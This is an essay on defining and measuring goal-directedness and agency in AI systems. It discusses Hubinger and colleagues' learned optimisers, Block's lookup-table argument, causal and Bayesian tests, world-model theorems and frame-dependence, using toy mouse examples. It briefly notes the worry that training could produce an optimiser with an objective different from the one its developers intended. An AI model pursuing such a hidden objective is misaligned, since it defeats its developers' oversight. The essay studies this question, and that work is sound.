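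The belief and desire must also cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as "the right way".

AI safety researchers have more often looked for internal search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

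Neither adaptation nor search requires the other. The algorithm that repeats whichever lever pull was rewarded adapts to a new reward rule, but it never compares predicted outcomes. A software mouse might calculate its chance of getting cheese from each move, using a stored figure of 0.75 for the ice, and pick the better move. If someone reverses the ice's effect without updating the stored figure, the mouse will make the same choices as before. It is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but by itself it fails the causal test.

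In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023), Patrick Butlin uses a similar distinction to separate grades of agency. He argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. On this view, the lever algorithm would be an agent that does not act for reasons, although Kenton and colleagues based their definition on the idea that agents act for reasons.

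Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, proposed six properties of agency in 2020: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Flexibility is close to adaptation. Planning means considering many courses of action, and consequentialism means choosing among them by the value of their outcomes, so together they resemble internal search. Self-awareness concerns whether the system understands that it is part of the world it affects, scale concerns how distant the outcomes it cares about can be, and coherence concerns whether its parts work towards a single plan. Kenton and colleagues comment that Ngo means a much stronger kind of agency than they do, and that each property is open to interpretation.

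### Reading internal states as beliefs

Unlike these proposals, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a mathematical test for whether a physical state is a belief. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only indirect evidence about the state of the world. The test requires an "interpretation map", which assigns to each internal state of the system a set of probabilities about the hidden world. When an observation moves the system from one internal state to another, the assigned probabilities must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those probabilities.

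Suppose some cheese lies to the left or right of a small robot, with equal chances, and stays there. The robot sniffs several times, and each sniff points to the correct side with probability 0.8. Its only internal state is a counter n that goes up by one for "right" and down by one for "left". The following map then works:

belief that the cheese is on the right = 4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 1)

A sniff of "right" should multiply the odds of "right" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and adding one to n has this effect. The belief is 0.5 when n is 0, 0.8 when n is 1, and about 0.94 when n is 2. If the robot finally goes right when n is positive and left when n is negative, it acts optimally on these beliefs.

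How the system works limits which maps are possible. If the counter reset to 0 on reaching 3, the robot would be in the same state after three sniffs of "right" as before it started. The map would have to assign that state a belief of 0.5, but Bayes' theorem gives about 0.98 after the three sniffs, so this interpretation of the counter would fail.

The test is still permissive, since even a rock passes it. A rock has one relevant state and one available action, so someone can assign it a fixed belief about a world from which it receives no information, and its only action is automatically the best one. The test also does not require adaptation. If the sniffs began to point to the wrong side 80% of the time, the robot would keep following them and still pass, because its states can still be read as beliefs about a world in which the sniffs are reliable. A later paper from the same line of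 work, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), drops internal states and interprets only a system's external behaviour, which puts it with the behaviourist definitions.

### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument that inner workings matter concerns intelligence rather than goals. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He first gives behaviourists the best definition he can find, that intelligence is the *capacity* to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person keeps this capacity, as does someone who pretends to be stupid, so these familiar counterexamples to behaviourism don't refute this definition. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define "sensibly" without relying on the concept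 of intelligence.

His argument then goes as follows:

1. On this definition, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever an interrogator types for an hour is intelligent, at least in conversation.
2. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough for someone to type in an hour.
3. A team of programmers could therefore, in principle, list every string that forms a conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
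4. A simple machine could hold this list. After each remark, it would find a string that begins with the conversation so far and type out the next sentence.
5. This machine has the capacity in question.
6. The machine is not intelligent.
7. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and the processing behind the behaviour matters.

Behaviourists can object that the list in the third premise and the machine in the fourth are possible only in principle. At 100 keystrokes a minute on a keyboard with 30 keys, an hour of typing could produce any of 30⁶⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁸⁸⁶³, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Only some of the strings are sensible, but nobody could store even those. Possibility in principle is enough for Block, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He extends the argument to a robot with senses by supposing that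 its senses deliver finely grained digital signals, like the frames of a film, so the number of possible inputs in a given time is again finite.

Most of the dispute is about the sixth premise. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of and wrote down every clever reply. A critic might say the same is true of any computer program. Block answers that programmers could instead build in general methods for learning and solving problems, and such a machine's replies would be its own. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

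*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the inference, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. The machine has an obvious shortcoming in its behaviour, since its replies run out after an hour. Block regards this limit as unimportant because programmers could in principle prepare a machine for a test of any given length. However, no single machine would be ready for every length, so a behaviourist can still say that any such machine has a narrower capacity than a person.

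Block's argument allows for intelligent systems that work differently from a human brain. He imagines Martians whose psychology differs from ours as one engineering design differs from another, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that one kind of processing is not good enough for intelligence. He admits he cannot say much about the "richness" his machine lacks.

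### A table that adapts

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table. The table needs only 4,520 entries, one for each position in which a player has to move. Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching player reads the new rules and plays well, but the player using the table keeps making rows of three. The causal definition seems to let us tell the players apart without looking inside them.

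However, someone could add a second table for the reversed game and a switch that selects between them. With 9,040 entries, the table player now adapts to this change as well as the searching player does. The same trick works for the mouse. Leaving out chance, its aim can affect its position in the four ways listed earlier, and there may be cheese on the right, on the left, in both squares or in neither. A table can list a policy for all 16 combinations:

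| Effect of aiming | Position of cheese | Stored policy |
|---|---|---|
| reaches the square aimed for | right | aim right |
| reaches the square aimed for | left | aim left |
| reaches the opposite square | right | aim left |
| reaches the opposite square | left | aim right |
| any of the other 12 combinations | | aim left |

A device with this table passes Kenton and colleagues' test. When its aim works normally, moving the cheese from right to left changes its policy, so the mechanism for the cheese has an arrow to the mechanism for the choice. If the device ends up in the same square whatever it does, its policy is "aim left" wherever the cheese is, so the arrow passes the action cut. The response to the ice disappears when the cheese no longer depends on position, so that arrow is not terminal. The procedure therefore produces the same diagram for the device as for the hungry mouse.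 The valve with a grass detector was a smaller, two-row table of this kind.

The device needs a way to select the row that applies. An experimenter could supply a label, since the causal test requires that the system be able to detect the change. The device could instead rely on experience, using a larger table that lists the next move for every possible record of earlier successes and failures. Because the table fixes the moves, these records can differ only in their results, so ten trials need 1,023 entries and twenty need just over a million.

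Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes both tables because neither searches or represents an objective, and Ngo's excludes them because neither plans. A defender of the belief-desire theory would probably say that the row labels resemble beliefs but that no separate state functions as a desire. The table of records can pass Biehl and Virgo's test, although theirs is the most explicit definition of a belief. The device's internal state is its place in the table, which corresponds to everything it has observed. Someone can assign to each place the correct belief about the hidden world given those observations, and the beliefs will change as Bayes' theorem requires. If each stored move is the best one given the belief, the device meets both conditions.

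### Is the causal test behaviourist?

Block's definition of psychologism covers systems that are alike in what they would do under other inputs as well as in what they actually do. If two systems would adapt in the same way to every change in the effects of their actions, the causal definition classifies them the same way, even if one searches and the other consults a table. The causal definition is therefore behaviourist in Block's sense, though it covers a wider range of conditions than behaviourist definitions usually do.

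The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued in 2020 that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, not structure. He reasoned that people want to know whether an AI system is goal-directed so they can predict whether it will be safe and competitive with other systems, and both depend only on what the system does. If two systems behaved identically but differed in goal-directedness, the difference would be useless for these predictions. He meant a system's complete behaviour in every environment, which nobody could record. He accepted that researchers would have to study source code or neural activity in practice, but only to work out the behaviour, not as part of the definition.

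Critics compared goals to anger. Anger helps to predict whether someone will throw a punch, but two equally angry people may behave differently because one is tired, and a person can feign anger perfectly. A property that helps to predict behaviour may therefore be a cause of that behaviour rather than consist in it. Shimi conceded that his argument from prediction probably failed as stated, but he still held that systems with the same complete behaviour should get the same verdict on goal-directedness.

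This seems right for his purpose. A person has as much reason to run from a robot controlled by an enormous table as from one that plans, if either would pursue them through every obstacle. The sixth premise of Block's argument is also less convincing when applied to goals. It is natural to deny that a copied chess move shows intelligence, but less natural to deny that a homing torpedo steered by commands from a stored list pursues its target.

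Another answer is that the causal approach is not behaviourist, because an investigator can also add variables for a system's inner parts and change those. In the software mouse that calculates its chances, changing the stored figure from 0.75 to 0.25 reverses its choice wherever the cheese is. In the 16-row table, changing one entry affects only one combination. A programmer could make the calculating mouse avoid cheese by reversing a single sign, but the table would need four new entries. This ease of changing the goal is Flint's retargetability, and it reflects a real difference in structure. The table's builder could add a column for each goal and a switch between them, but would then have to fill in every column.

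This answer shows that causal models can describe inner roles, but it doesn't show that Kenton and colleagues' definition requires any. Their definition departs from behaviourism instead by considering how a system was created. A strict behaviourist would have to treat the factory-made thermostat and its storm-assembled copy alike, because they would behave identically in every future situation. Kenton and colleagues' definition can distinguish them because only the factory-made one came from a process that would have adapted.

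### The good regulator theorem

The table shows that adaptation does not logically require search. It may still require a system to contain information about the world, and several theorems are meant to prove that it does. The earliest is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

In their setting, a regulator chooses an action in response to the state of a system, and together they determine an outcome. A good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. In the heated room from earlier, suppose it is equally likely to be 10 °C or 5 °C outside. A controller that supplies 2 kilowatts at 10 °C and 3 at 5 °C always keeps the room at 20 °C, so the entropy is zero. If it supplied 2 kilowatts in both cases, the room would be at 20 °C or 15 °C and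 the entropy would be 1 bit. Choosing between 2 and 3 at random, regardless of the weather, would give 1.5 bits.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a deterministic function of the system's state. To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. Shifting all of that probability to whichever outcome is more common overall makes the result more predictable, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, always taking the same one is simpler and leaves the outcome unchanged. Conant and Ashby call the resulting assignment of actions to states a model of the system.

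As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, this is a weak sense of "model". The function may assign the same action to every state. In a perfectly insulated room that is already at 20 °C, the best rule is to leave the heater off whatever the weather, and by Conant and Ashby's standard this rule is a model of the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator responds to the state itself, so it does not explain how a regulator might infer a state it cannot observe. It does not cover regulators that are only nearly optimal. Low entropy also does not guarantee the right temperature. A controller that supplied 1 kilowatt when it was 10 °C outside and 2 kilowatts when it was 5 °C would keep the room at a steady 15 °C, and would count as equally good as one that kept it at 20 °C.

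A lookup table counts as a model under the theorem, which requires only a list that pairs each state with an action.

### Coping with many environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* gives a stricter result for agents that do well under many changes to their environment. Its method, described in an earlier section, finds the mixture of two environments at which the agent's best decision switches. A simple case shows how to work out a probability from that switch.

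A mouse chooses between two doors and gets the cheese if it is behind the one it picks. The cheese is behind the right-hand door with probability q, which the investigator does not know. The experimenter tells the mouse that she will move the cheese to the left with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The right-hand door is then the better choice as long as

(1 − m) × q > 0.5

If an optimal mouse switches to the left-hand door when m passes 0.444, q must be 0.5/(1 − 0.444), or about 0.9. The investigator has learned where the cheese usually is by watching only the mouse.

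The same method can find causes. Suppose a bell sometimes rings in another room. The experimenter forces it to ring, tells the mouse, and finds the switching point at m = 0.444. She then forces it to stay silent and finds the switching point at m = 0.167, which corresponds to q = 0.6. Because the switching point changed, the bell must influence where the cheese goes. If the cheese's position had influenced the bell instead, forcing the bell would not have changed the switching point.

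The theorem generalises this to all the variables that affect the agent's utility. It makes several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which affects its utility directly but does not affect the rest of the environment.
- The best policy is not the same in every environment.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and responds without further training.
- It does well under every local change, meaning one that fixes a variable or relabels its values, and under every random mixture of such changes.
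- The investigator knows the agent's utility function.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, optimal policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities exactly. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable matters but never changes the expected utility. If the agent may lose up to δ of expected utility compared with the best policy, the investigator recovers an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the example with the doors, a mouse that may lose up to 0.05 could switch at any point where (1 − m)q is between 0.475 and 0.525. The investigator's estimate of q would then lie between 0.86 and 0.95. With errors of this kind, the investigator may miss very weak causal influences.

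Here, containing a model means that the agent's policies together carry the same information as the model. Someone could work out the model from the full set of policies, or the best policies from the model.

The first assumption excludes the mouse on the ice, because its aim affects its position, which in turn affects its chance of getting cheese. According to the paper, the result can probably be extended to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. The third assumption matters more for the causal definition. A mouse that needs a hundred trials to adjust to new ice can pass Kenton and colleagues' test without knowing anything about that ice beforehand, because it gets the information from the trials. The theorem implies only that the earlier training and the new trials must together contain enough information to identify the model.

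### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every such goal its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They assume nothing about how the agent works or whether its preferences are rational.

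From the policy alone, they can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For ice on which the mouse reaches the square it aims for with probability 0.75, this gives:

| Longest sequence of sub-goals (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
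| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still encode the ice accurately if it maintains that rate over very long sequences. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at n = 101 and δ = 0 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not encode that the transition can happen at all.

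In the proof, the agent bets on its own attempts. Suppose the mouse must try to step right ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt, and can aim to succeed either at most r times or more than r times. With P = 0.75, its chance of more than seven successes is 0.53 and its chance of more than eight is 0.24. An optimal mouse therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 7 and "at most r" when r is 8. This switch alone shows that P is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the switch would narrow the range to between about 0.744 and 0.754. The investigator can read the mouse's preference from its policy without waiting for the outcomes. If δ is above zero, the mouse may switch at the wrong value of r, which widens the range.

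The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such agents need not reveal anything about the exact probabilities. To reach the right-hand square in one step, the mouse only has to know which move is more likely to take it there.

They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, and to less general agents.

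*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "world model" for many different things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of approximately correct transition probabilities, and they count an agent as containing one if an algorithm can calculate it from the agent's policy. They explicitly do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent takes it to be like. To recover the agent's own view, one can instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to some model it has. The same proof then recovers that model, but it assumes that the agent has something like beliefs rather than proving it.

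Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. Suppose two lamps always come on together when the mouse presses a pedal. To achieve any goal involving the lamps, the mouse needs to know only what the pedal does to the pair. To adapt to someone disconnecting one lamp, the mouse also needs to know whether that lamp was switching on the other. The causal definition is about changes to the environment, like this one.

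### Do the theorems rule out the table?

The theorems apply equally to a lookup table and a planner, because the methods their proofs use to extract a world model need only the agent's policy. If a table lists a near-optimal policy for every environment or goal that a theorem covers, an investigator can extract a world model from it as they can from a planner, so by this standard the table contains a model.

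The theorems do imply that whoever filled in the table must have had the equivalent of an accurate model, unless the entries are correct by an extraordinary coincidence. Block could accept this, because his programmers also needed to know a great deal about conversation. He objects to how the machine uses what they wrote down. The theorems also concern systems far more reliable than the causal definition requires. The valve with a grass detector, for example, adapts to one change, and anyone studying its policy could learn only whether each type of grass needs water.

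A more practical objection to the table is its size. Suppose an environment has 20 variables with two values each. An experimenter can leave each variable alone, reverse it, or fix it at either value, which makes 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. The table needs a policy for each combination, and more if random mixtures are allowed. If no variable has more than three direct causes, a causal model of the same environment needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities. A real system that handles all these changes but can store far fewer than a trillion entries must generate its policies from something more compact.

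*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, which focuses on how an agent represents and uses its goal, draws an analogy with simple computing machines. Some of these machines can follow several possibilities at once and others only one, but for every machine of the first kind there is one of the second that gives the same answers. Inputs and outputs alone therefore don't determine which kind a machine is. However, the second kind can need far more states. To check whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string is a 1, a machine of the first kind needs 11 states and one of the second kind needs 1,024. If investigators know that a machine performs this check correctly with only 50 states, they can infer that it is of the first kind. Similarly, a system's behaviour combined with a limit on its size can be good evidence about its inner workings, even if a lookup table could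 produce the same behaviour.

This evidence favours compact processing, but not necessarily search. The mouse on the ice can handle every combination of p and q with one rule, which is to aim right if p and q are both above one half or both below it, and to aim left otherwise. A mouse that follows this rule has to register how the ice works and where the cheese usually is. It never compares the two moves, and no part of it represents cheese as something to get.

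## How the verdict depends on the choice of variables and boundaries

Every test so far began with an already chosen list of variables. Kenton and colleagues call this choice a frame, and they accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on it. A different frame can change which outcome a system seems to pursue, or whether it seems to be an agent at all.

### Leaving out a variable

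Suppose a modeller studying the mouse on the ice overlooks the cheese. Her model contains only the mouse's choice of direction, its final position, and the mechanisms for both. The cheese is still in the box, on the right in 90% of trials. When she reverses the effect of the ice, the mouse aims left, so she draws an arrow from the mechanism for position to the mechanism for the choice. Nothing in her model depends on position, so the arrow passes the outcome cut automatically. It also passes the action cut, because the mouse stops responding if a conveyor belt sets its position. She concludes that position is the mouse's utility, although it was only a means in the model with the cheese.

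This follows from a general rule that Kenton and colleagues state. If a model leaves out a utility but includes its direct causes, their procedure labels those causes as utilities. If it leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. For example, if the model includes the mouse's position and the cheese but not where the mouse aimed, the procedure labels the position as the decision.

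The result also depends on how often the cheese is on each side, even though the model leaves it out. If the cheese had been on each side equally often, the mouse would have had no reason to respond to the ice, and the modeller would have found no agent.

Kenton and colleagues' own example is a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint affects the thermometer that a factory builds, which affects whether its readings are correct. Three modellers include different variables:

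| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | neither | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | not included | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | not included |

They deny that these results contradict one another, because "the mechanism for the thermometer" refers to different things in the two models. In the model with all three variables, it is the process that turns a blueprint into a thermometer. In the model without the blueprint, it is the process that determines which thermometers get built, including the designer's choice. Changing the temperature scale would lead to different thermometers in either case.

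### Mechanisms with and without the label

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on, moves, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The causal procedure finds an agent if the model includes a mechanism for each of these three variables, but not if it includes only the variables themselves. MacDermott and colleagues consider this arbitrary because the two are essentially the same causal model.

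Strictly, the step that draws the arrows would stop with an error, because it requires exactly one mechanism for each ordinary variable. Only the later step, which looks for terminal edges, would output "no agent". That output would not be evidence about the mouse, because nobody would have changed anything the mouse could adapt to.

For the mouse on the ice, two modellers who include the same variables and draw the same arrows can't get different results by changing which variables they label as mechanisms. It would be more worrying if they could. Kenton and colleagues' rules require three of the six variables to be mechanisms and forbid arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, so any variable that influences a mechanism must also be a mechanism. The mouse's choice depends on its decision rule, which depends on how the ice works and where the cheese usually is. If the choice were a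 mechanism, those three variables would have to be mechanisms too, making at least four. The same reasoning excludes the position and the cheese, which leaves only the original labelling.

Some graphs allow more than one labelling. If one variable influences two others, and both influence a fourth, either of the middle two can be labelled a mechanism. The modeller then needs to know something about the variables themselves, such as how quickly they change.

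### Counting actions as outcomes

MEG requires a list of outcomes that the system might care about, though it doesn't require mechanism variables. Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, and a mouse always goes left even though it can see where the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so its score for wanting cheese is zero. If the investigator allows a utility function that rewards going left, the mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69.

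A mouse that always goes to the cheese goes each way half the time, so a utility function about its moves alone predicts nothing. A function that rewards particular moves in response to particular observations fits perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that, given a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy therefore has the maximum goal-directedness score for its own actions. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

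Their remedy is to leave the system's actions off the list of outcomes, but a trivial goal can reappear in an outcome one step later. On the original ice, a mouse that always aims left also scores 0.69 for being in the left-hand square, because aiming left is the best way to get there. Position is a legitimate outcome, so the investigator can't simply leave it off the list too. She can instead test the mouse with the effect of the ice reversed. If it still aims left, its score over the original and reversed trials together falls to zero.

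The score also depends on how much detail the variables record. Suppose a mouse always chooses a five-gram piece of cheese over a two-gram piece. If the outcome variable records only whether the mouse gets cheese, both choices are equally good and the score is zero. If it records the weight, the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness provided by a particular set of variables, so a low score need not mean that the system has no goal.

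### Four commitments behind a verdict of agency

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, and that these cases are examples. They divide Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition of agency into four properties: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that an investigator must make an arbitrary commitment for each property.

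An example from the physicist Niels Bohr illustrates the choice of boundary. When a person uses a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program can include its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the best policy can change with the boundary. This shows that the description of an agent can vary, but it doesn't show that the verdict on whether something is an agent varies too. A person exploring a dark room with a stick would change their technique if the stick bent, whichever side of the boundary it was on.

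The second property distinguishes a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it. For this property, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who admit that their results depend on the choice of variables. This supports Abel and colleagues' thesis more strongly, because that choice can determine whether the procedure finds an agent, as it did for the mouse.

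A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C" can be said to have the goal of giving that output, and a utility function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals, an investigator needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. MEG excludes the all-zero function because that function predicts behaviour no better than chance. Using MEG is itself a commitment, as Abel and colleagues would point out, but people attribute goals largely to explain and predict behaviour, so there is good reason to reject a goal that does neither.

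Whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on how it is described. A policy that pairs each observation with an action can be called adaptive because its output varies with its input, or fixed because the same input always produces the same output. The causal definition removes much of this freedom by specifying which changes count. But the modeller still has to choose how long a round lasts, and that choice determined whether the program with two levers counted as changing its policy or merely following it.

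Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a precise definition of frames to later work. They also move rather quickly from the claim that a commitment is needed to the claim that it is arbitrary. For example, they claim that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another, which leaves open the possibility that some systems get the same verdict in every frame anyone would have reason to use.

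Reference frames for agency, unlike those in physics, have no general rule for translating between them. A passenger on a train and a person on the platform disagree about the speed of a suitcase, but either can work out the other's figure from the speed of the train. For agency, there are rules for particular cases. One can work out how the arrows in the thermometer model change when someone removes the blueprint, and Jørgensen and colleagues' proof provides a rule for the actor-critic system at two levels of detail. Kenton and colleagues hope to study the removal of variables more generally, which would show when two frames describe the same agent and when they really conflict.

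### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments concerns how finely an investigator specifies a goal. A mouse that goes to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, to eat now or keep for later, and it may want the whole cheese or only the protein. One can describe a goal by listing statements that would be true if the system achieved it, and make the goal more specific by adding another statement. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could tell which list describes the system's goal. They think this would take precise definitions of goals, and that such definitions are impractical and may not extend beyond toy examples.

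A related problem arises when we replace one statement of a goal with a similar one. If a mouse wants to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether cream cheese, or the legal right to some cheese, would satisfy that goal.

Experiments can settle many of these questions. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or only calories, a modeller can add a variable for the calories it receives. The experimenter then applies the outcome cut by feeding the mouse the same number of calories in every trial, whether or not it reaches the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to where the cheese usually is, the cheese was only a means to calories. The cheese then no longer counts as a utility in the model with calories, just as the position no longer counted as one in the model with cheese. Adding another variable might show the same about calories, so calling something a utility never rules out a further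 purpose that the model omits.

No finite number of experiments can rule out every more detailed description, and this is true of other properties as well as goals. A chemist who finds that a salt dissolves in water has not shown that it would dissolve in every shape of vessel, but she tests the exceptions that seem likely and does not conclude that solubility is subjective. Similarly, an investigator can establish that a mouse wants some kind of food without yet knowing whether it would accept mozzarella.

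Other questions about detail may have no answer. A mouse can't detect who legally owns a piece of cheese, so a change in ownership alone couldn't affect its policy. Its goal is less specific than any description that says who owns the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an investigator who insists on one exact description will sometimes look for something that doesn't exist.

### Does relative mean subjective?

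Rajcic and Søgaard argue more broadly that a measurement of goal-directedness is not objective, because it depends on the framework used to model the system. But ordinary causal claims also depend on a choice of variables. In the garden from the first section, the grass is always green, because the sprinkler runs whenever it doesn't rain. A model containing only the rain and the grass has no arrow between them, since changing the weather never changes the grass's colour. If the model also contains the sprinkler, an experimenter can keep it off and see that the grass is green on wet days and brown on dry ones, so the model has an arrow from rain to grass.

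Whether the arrow exists therefore depends on the frame, but the effect of rain on grass isn't a matter of opinion. We use one model to ask what happens when the sprinkler is free to respond, and the other to ask what happens when it isn't. Once someone has chosen the question, the answer depends only on how the garden works. Likewise, when the cheese in the box is usually on the right, two investigators can independently check whether the mouse's rule responds to the ice.

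Two papers from 2026 take a similar position. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* makes agenthood relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system and which of its features count as objects. It argues that this doesn't make agenthood an arbitrary effect of the observer, because its claims compare systems under the same choices. *The Veto Variable* addresses the worry that attributing a goal is a matter of interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the objectives under consideration.

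Stating the interpretation explicitly lets other people check the result, but it doesn't make the interpretation a good one. An investigator can state that she is scoring a policy for its own actions, but the maximum score still won't show whether the policy has a goal. A company that wanted its product to look harmless could publish a correct score for a list of outcomes that left out the worrying ones.

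This reply to Rajcic and Søgaard therefore allows an objective answer to whether a system pursues a particular outcome, given particular variables, but not to whether it has a goal when no variables are specified. In practice, the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and to use the measures only in suitable settings.

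### Using time scale to identify mechanisms

Which variables count as mechanisms would be less open to choice if it were determined by how fast they change. A mouse can adapt only to changes that last long enough for it to learn about them, so a variable could count as a mechanism if it changes slowly compared with the system's learning.

Suppose a mouse takes 20 trials to learn that the cheese's usual side has changed. If the usual side changes every 1,000 trials, the mouse follows a settled rule in 98% of trials, and an experimenter has plenty of time to record the rule. If it changes every 40 trials, the mouse follows a settled rule in only half of them. If it changes every 10 trials, the mouse never settles on a rule that the experimenter could record. But a mouse that learns in two trials would follow a settled rule in 80% of trials even if the usual side changed every 10.

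Both rates can be measured, so the modeller cannot decide by taste whether the cheese's usual side can serve as a mechanism. The answer is a matter of degree, though, and is clear only where the rates are far apart. Many systems also change at several rates. A person adapts during a journey and over a lifetime, and the species adapts over many generations. Each rate gives a sensible way to separate rules from events, and a different answer about what adapts. Time scale therefore narrows the modeller's options to a few, but not always to one. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* requires investigators to state two horizons, one for how far ahead an action can make a difference and one for how long the object has to remain stable.

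Time scale helps less when someone makes a decision only once. A firm that launches a single product has no earlier launches to learn from, so the modeller can't measure how fast it learns. The modeller has to ask what the firm would have done if it had known beforehand that customers were different, and count whatever the firm could have known about as part of the mechanism.

### What makes one frame better than another

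Kenton and colleagues offer some criteria for choosing variables, partly drawn from earlier work on causal models:

- Variables should represent things that matter in the situation, either because an agent might use them or because they might be valuable in themselves.
- It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, and the same goes for its mechanism.
- The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping.
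- Variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another by definition.

The requirement that variables be logically independent excludes some trivial goals. A modeller cannot add the outcome "the mouse aimed left", because its value follows by definition from where the mouse aimed. The mouse's position is allowed, because on ice a mouse can end up somewhere other than where it aimed. The requirement also allows a variable for truthfulness, so it does not settle the case of the woman who always tells the truth.

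These criteria exclude badly formed variables, but they do not determine which well-formed frame to use. All three thermometer models satisfy them, and so does the mouse model without the cheese. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose by predictive or explanatory power.

The mouse example shows how such a principle could work. The modeller who left out the cheese believes that the mouse wants to be on the right, so she expects it to aim right on the original ice and left on the reversed ice. Both predictions fail if someone moves the cheese to the left. Her model is correct for only two of the four combinations of ice and cheese position, while the model that includes the cheese is correct for all four. The model with the cheese is the better frame because its predictions hold under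 more interventions, and both modellers could agree on this after running the experiments.

The thermometer frames do not compete in this way. The modeller who left out the blueprint and the one who included everything both expect a new temperature scale to lead to different thermometers. They agree about every experiment that both models cover and disagree only about whether to call the thermometer a decision. A factory manager might find one model more convenient, and a designer the other.

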